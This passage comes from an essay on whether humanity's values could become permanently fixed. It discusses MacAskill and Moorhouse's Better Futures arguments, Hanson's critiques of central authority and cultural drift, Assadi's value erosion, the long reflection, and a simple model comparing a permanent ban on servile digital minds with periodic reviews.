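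MacAskill's story therefore depends on each period making the next one safer as well as longer. Better surveillance and more reliable AI systems might make each period safer from threats that the leaders understand. It is harder to see how they could keep halving the risk from a physical event or an alien civilisation that nobody had foreseen.

### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. He attributes most of the fall to something other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He doesn't give a calculation, but a simple model can show what would have to be true for the estimate to hold.

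*Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it does, a 10 per cent rating for how well it flourishes. Suppose this means that a surviving civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 1, and that every other outcome is worth 0. The overall chance of success is then 8 per cent, and the variance is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. Learning whether civilisation survives would reduce the variance by only 0.0016 on average, about 2 per cent. This supports the second part of MacAskill's estimate, because if most surviving civilisations would fall far short of the best future, survival accounts for little of the variation in how good the future is.

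The variance would fall by a third only if there were also about a 32 per cent chance that events this century settled whether a surviving civilisation succeeded. MacAskill cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100 at 90 per cent. If nothing would be settled without it, the chance that its arrival would lead to a settled outcome has to be about 35 per cent. For that to happen, the necessary technology would have to work, somebody would have to use it, and the result would have to survive everything that came later. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before, the combined chance would be almost exactly 35 per cent. With 50 per cent for each, the variance would fall by only about 13 per cent.

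So an estimate of a third is defensible for someone who already finds the mechanisms convincing, but the essay gives a sceptic little reason to accept it. The estimate also depends heavily on how much value the largest futures could contain. Tarsney's main calculation assumes 300 million people around each star, but he also considers computers that support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives per star. If such futures are possible, almost all the variance may come from whether one of them happens.

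A fall in variance also doesn't prove that anyone's choices matter, because variance would fall if scientists proved this century that selection would produce the same values whatever we did. And an event might settle a great deal even though no one could predict whether it would be good. For example, giving rulers endless lives could preserve their prejudices or give them time to learn from their mistakes. MacAskill's third condition, predictability, therefore needs a separate argument for each event.

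### Replies to MacAskill

When MacAskill summarised the essay in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a reader asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions held conflicting values. The reader suggested that they might fight until only one was left, and that some might want to create successors unlike themselves. The reader expected natural selection to take over, leaving the future no more settled than the course of evolution on Earth. This is a good objection to the claim that immortality or AI-run institutions would be enough to make values persist. MacAskill's answer has to be that either one group becomes dominant or strong defences stop the rivals from conquering each other. He concedes in a note that even such defences wouldn't stop ideas from spreading across borders.

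A commenter in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* drew a gloomier conclusion from the same mechanisms, arguing that if people redesign themselves and their descendants, and selection acts on beliefs, future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neither good nor bad on balance. Moorhouse, who wrote parts of the series with MacAskill, replied that they had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant.

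Future minds could be very different from ours and still value happiness or dislike pain, so their strangeness alone doesn't establish the commenter's conclusion. But the objection casts doubt on any prediction that relies on future people resembling us. The more thoroughly people can redesign themselves, the longer the results might last, and the harder it is to say today which first steps would lead to good outcomes.

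### Starting points that stop mattering

Early choices could matter less if values kept drifting, if selection favoured one set of values, or if reflection led to agreement, but none of these would remove every effect.

Constant drift weakens the effect of an early choice most when a civilisation keeps moving among a limited set of values, because its later values eventually no longer depend on where it started. Tarsney points out in a note that an unbiased random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down, behaves differently. If a society starts one step higher on a scale of moral quality, its expected position is one step higher at every later date, but this advantage soon becomes small compared with the uncertainty. After 10,000 steps the society will typically be about 100 steps from its starting point, and its head start raises the chance of being above any particular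 level by at most about 0.8 percentage points.

Selection can reduce the effect of the starting mix of values to little more than a delay. Suppose that library-builders compete with a group whose numbers grow 1 per cent faster per generation. If the library-builders begin with 90 per cent of the population instead of 10 per cent, their rivals take over about 440 generations later, or about 130,000 years if each generation lasts 300 years. The founders' choices would matter for longer if the competition ended before the takeover, as it does in Shulman's race for a limited number of galaxies. They would also matter for longer for any goals that didn't affect how fast their holders spread.

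Reflection could lead people with different starting values to the same conclusion. In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought ask who, under good conditions, would come to accept the correct moral view and act on it. Perhaps almost nobody would agree with anyone who started with different preferences. Perhaps humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Or perhaps a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would agree.

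According to the essay, the human-only version is less likely than people often assume. If the best future is a very specific one, shared human instincts probably aren't precise enough to lead everyone to it. People would have to be guided by something that other minds could also recognise, such as better arguments for the correct view or something about good experiences themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect widespread agreement, but they think we should often act as if broad agreement were possible, because we could then achieve more.

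Whether the founders set out to build libraries or observatories would matter less if careful thought would lead their descendants to the same values from either goal. It would matter far more whether the descendants could think freely, because a founder who made the first goal immune to argument could keep them from ever reaching those values.

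## Whether fixed or changing values would make the better future

A founder who makes a goal immune to argument can protect a terrible mistake as effectively as a moral achievement. Whether this is good depends on how sound the founder's values are and what would replace them if they could change.

### Locking in a mistake

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that we should make as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in. Past societies were confident that slavery was acceptable, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no comparable errors. Our treatment of farm animals may be one. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, which Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls an apparent moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear.

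Founders could be right about most things and still lock in a bad future. Suppose a good future requires correct answers to ten independent moral questions, and the founders have a 90 per cent chance of answering each one correctly. Their chance of getting all ten right is about 35 per cent.

MacAskill wants a "morally exploratory" world, in which people try out many ways of living and better norms tend to replace worse ones over time. Ideally, this would include a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. Ord suggests it might last centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years.

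Delaying expansion by even a million years would put only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range. Each year of delay shortens the distance craft can reach by about one light-year, and Ord's limit is 16.5 billion light-years. The bigger danger in waiting is that somebody else would start expanding first.

History gives us more reason to doubt our present values than to trust future change. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that our values come from the same history we are judging, so we would probably see progress in it however it had gone. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might admire more authoritarian values. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they could fade once human labour loses its economic value.

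### Who would keep the options open?

During a long reflection, somebody would have to stop every unauthorised launch for centuries or longer. According to *Long reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, Felix Stocker (*Reflecting on the Long Reflection*) and Hanson (*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, 2021) raise a related objection. They argue that people can't set up such a period without first making some of the decisions it was meant to postpone, such as which technologies to ban and who could take part.

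The entry adds that safety often conflicts with keeping options open, so humanity can't simply secure its safety first and then turn to its options. For example, a government that bans research into a dangerous weapon also closes off whatever else that research might have led to.

MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He discusses international norms that would stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. He expects that without such limits, the ideologies with the greatest military power would suppress the others.

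The paradox is more serious the more power the guardians need. An agency that only blocks launches leaves people free to argue about everything else. But it has to inspect every launch site and defeat anyone who resists, and an agency that strong could easily take on other tasks. *Better Futures*, from Forethought, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. An expiry date helps only if someone other than the agency can enforce it. Otherwise, the agency's leaders could keep extending their terms.

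In the same series, MacAskill describes a broader aim he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. The long reflection is one version of this. Another might be a group of well-defended powers with no common ruler, though none could stop another from leaving early.

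### Hanson's case against central limits

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, Hanson accuses him of mixing up two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over and enforce its own values, or competition in a stable universe might gradually make the fittest values the most common.

Hanson doubts the takeover, because immortality guarantees neither power nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but it "rots". The only scenario for a takeover that Hanson finds remotely adequate is "foom", in which one AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined, and he is sceptical that this will happen. He adds that even a power ruling Earth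 would meet aliens in roughly a billion years.

Some of these comparisons are weak. Firms and nations change partly because new people replace old ones, and software rots largely because programmers keep changing it and the systems around it. An institution that consulted exact copies of its original judges, on hardware it controlled, would avoid much of this change. The chance that aliens would eventually overthrow bad values is little comfort, since a billion years under those values would still be a disaster. Hanson's point about rivals is much stronger, because the Forethought argument for stable institutions assumes that one power has already won.

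His objection to MacAskill's remedy doesn't depend on foom. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that a central authority that could regulate competition would make them converge much faster. He thinks many people want such an authority because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He thinks MacAskill is humbler than this, but doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past. He therefore expects little from a long reflection and worries about whoever would run it.

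MacAskill's best answer is that a society can win by having more children or growing faster, neither of which makes it morally better. Hanson gives good reasons to fear the regulators, but those reasons don't show that the winners of an unregulated contest would have values worth spreading.

### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

Hanson now believes that competition between cultures is failing. He uses "cultural drift" to mean that norms move away from what helps a society survive. This differs from value drift as defined here, because a society could deliberately choose a norm that later destroyed it.

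*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay based on an interview with Hanson, quotes his argument that cultural evolution works only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in the norms themselves. He says hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and those into a single global elite culture. With peace, health and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson expects the population to shrink, innovation to stop in about 50 to 100 years, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually build a new civilisation.

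Part of this fits his defence of competition well, because a central authority that standardised values would reduce variety further. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, he lists eight possible remedies, several of which would restore variety or selection. They include splitting the world into dozens of insular cultures, letting capitalism run matters such as marriage and law, and returning to premodern levels of war, which the people he polled found quite undesirable but fairly likely.

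Hanson's favourite remedy fits his earlier view less well. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* proposes that a large polity adopt futarchy, a system in which people choose the outcomes they want and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. Perhaps 30 per cent of the weight would go to a sacred long-term goal, such as bringing forward the date when a million people live in space. He wants people to be proud to make sacrifices for this goal and ashamed to abandon it. The plan would in effect lock in one value while letting the methods change. If a single polity dominated the world, the plan would face his own objection to MacAskill. It would fit his earlier view better if many polities chose different goals and competed.

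The interviewer suspects that the worry about drift is circular. If our culture is badly adapted, better-adapted ones will replace it. We want to shield the parts we treasure from selection, but resisting selection is supposedly what made the culture badly adapted. By the standard of survival, an Amish future would be a success for cultural evolution. Hanson dislikes it partly because he expects one of his own sacred values, truth-seeking, to disappear. So he also cares which values win, which is hard to reconcile with letting competition alone decide.

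The interviewer also doubts the forecast. The economist Charles Jones, whose model of population and innovation Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people if it arrived early enough. That might save the economy but not anyone's values, because the machines' culture could drift too.

### When competition wears values away

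Assadi discusses a similar loss on a larger scale under the name "value erosion", a term he credits to the researcher Allan Dafoe. Value erosion occurs when competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could achieve. The resulting future could still be good, but it would fall dramatically short of the best one possible.

The argument is that what makes a trait spread differs from what makes it good. The two overlap somewhat, since evolution has produced many good things. But a perfect match would be strange, and if the best futures are vastly better than merely good ones, an imperfect match could lose most of the possible value.

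MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the more hopeful possibility that people who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so their values might gradually become dominant. But this process would favour patient people whether or not they were kind, since someone who wants a shrine to himself in every galaxy has just as much reason to save.

Even if value erosion would be terrible, we may be unable to do much about it. Assadi measures how tractable the problem is by the difference that effort would make:

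tractability = P(erosion) − P(erosion | effort)

He worries that value erosion is most likely if decision-makers have little influence over history, which is also when trying to prevent it would help least. Suppose, for illustration, that we think it equally likely that deliberate choices shape history and that competition does.

| What shapes history | Risk without effort | Risk with effort |
|---|---|---|
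| Deliberate choices | 10% | 5% |
| Competition | 60% | 59% |
| Average | 35% | 32% |

Most of the risk comes from the second row but most of the benefit from the first, so we would greatly overestimate what we could achieve if we judged by the size of the risk alone.

The attempt could also backfire, because a world government meant to stop value erosion might become a global tyranny. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state would be unusually stable, because its elites would have no outside society to compare themselves with and could stagnate without falling behind. In the illustration, a campaign that reduced the risk of value erosion by three percentage points but raised the risk of an equally bad, permanent tyranny by four would do more harm than good. Assadi suggests in a note that promoting cooperation between states may be better than promoting a world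 government.

### Could drift be correction?

A change in values that nobody chose might still be an improvement. If careful reflection led most agents to similar conclusions, a civilisation that drifted from its founders' goal might be moving towards values the founders would have accepted after more thought.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to expect such agreement, even under good conditions. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology improves, people can aim more precisely at what they ultimately want, and their aims may diverge. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become an unchanging state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Someone who thinks a good life means satisfying one's preferences would consider that a failure.

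Social pressure can also create agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People also haven't reflected very much yet, so their views could still move far apart, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

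Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and reasoning, but they might not remove disagreements that come from different starting points or different ideas about how to reflect. People also might not want to follow their advice. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers.

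Greater wealth might not help much either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

Moral facts, if they exist, wouldn't guarantee agreement. The truth may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it. If believing a moral claim automatically motivated people to act on it, they might avoid learning claims that would demand sacrifices. If it didn't, they might learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

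Without moral facts, agreement seems even less likely. Two people might both decide to maximise happiness and still disagree about what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument.

These are good reasons to doubt that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. But even if it would, much of the drift in the earlier cases wouldn't count as correction, because it doesn't happen for good reasons. Copying errors are accidents, and a taste for endless work spreads because tireless workers earn more. Founders who hope later generations will know better should care about how values change as well as whether they can.

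### Trade without agreement

People who never agree can still bargain. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may expect to gain more from compromising than from fighting for everything. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, one group wants a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get almost everything it wanted.

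Some goals can also share the same resources. Suppose library-builders and observatory-builders each own half the stars. If they build separately, each group gets half of what it would have achieved with all the stars. If one building could serve as both a library and an observatory, and do each job 90 per cent as well as a separate one, each group could get 90 per cent. But if the shared building did each job only half as well, they would gain nothing by combining.

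MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the gains from trade to be small when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. They also worry about threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. If bad things count for more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Trade is also less likely to help if only a few people hold power, because there may then be nobody to bargain for the correct moral view.

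Locking in many different values is less dangerous than locking in one, because a minority that turns out to be right can trade for at least some of what matters. Trade also favours fixed values, since a bargain meant to last a million years is worth little if one side's values may drift and nobody can enforce it. After considering these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if we survive, from under 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

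### A permanent ban and a permanent review

Founders could also fix a procedure for revising values instead of the values themselves. Suppose they worry about digital minds designed to enjoy serving others and never complain. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention such minds because their servitude might be wrong even though they would never protest.

One constitution bans the creation of these minds forever. Another starts with the same ban but requires a review every thousand years. At each review, citizens hear the arguments on both sides and can lift or restore the ban by a two-thirds vote, but no vote can abolish the reviews.

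The permanent ban protects potential servants even if later citizens become greedy or indifferent. It also works well over long distances, because a colony can compare its copy with the original text without waiting for instructions. But if the founders were wrong and these minds would have lived excellent lives, the ban might prevent trillions of them.

The ban could also fail without its wording changing. A manufacturer might design minds that don't enjoy serving but feel restless when they have no orders. Somebody would have to decide whether the ban covered them. Over thousands of years, such rulings could change what the ban covers as much as any vote could, creating a revision procedure the founders hadn't designed.

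The review preserves the chance to correct a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee any particular answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people may vote to show loyalty to their group, and that giving people what they want can produce very different results from pooling their best guesses about what is right. For example, citizens might want servants but believe that creating them is wrong. Digital citizens could also copy themselves to gain a two-thirds majority. If the citizens lifted the ban and created a trillion contented servants with votes, the servants might never agree to restore it. Denying the servants votes would exclude those with the most at stake from the decision.

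A simple model shows what the founders have to weigh. Let p be the probability that the ban is right. At each review, citizens replace a right rule with a wrong one with probability m, and a wrong rule with a right one with probability c. In the long run, the rule is right for a share c/(c + m) of the time, so the review does better than the permanent ban if

c/m > p/(1 − p)

If the founders are 80 per cent likely to be right, letting later citizens change the rule is better than the permanent ban only if their chance of correcting a mistake (c) is more than four times their chance of making one (m). With c at 50 per cent and m at 5 per cent, the rule is right about 91 per cent of the time. If both are 5 per cent, it is right only half the time, and the permanent ban is better. If the founders are 99 per cent likely to be right, c has to be more than 99 times m.

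In the model, citizens can always reverse a mistake. If lifting a justified ban became irreversible, as it might with a trillion voters content with the change, a 5 per cent risk of lifting it at each review would add up to 64 per cent over twenty reviews. The founders could reduce this risk by letting citizens lift the ban in only one star system at first, or letting a smaller majority restore it. But each safeguard is another fixed rule that the founders might get wrong. If later citizens can change the procedure, they may weaken it step by step until nothing is left, but if they can't, a badly designed procedure could last as long as a bad ban.

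A vote across the Milky Way would take far longer than a thousand years, so the reviews would have to be local. Some colonies would probably lift the ban while others kept it, and people who wanted servants could move to a colony that allowed them. Founders who couldn't accept such servants anywhere would need the permanent ban and a way to enforce it at every star. Less certain founders might prefer to let the colonies differ, since each could then see how its neighbours' choices had turned out before its next vote.
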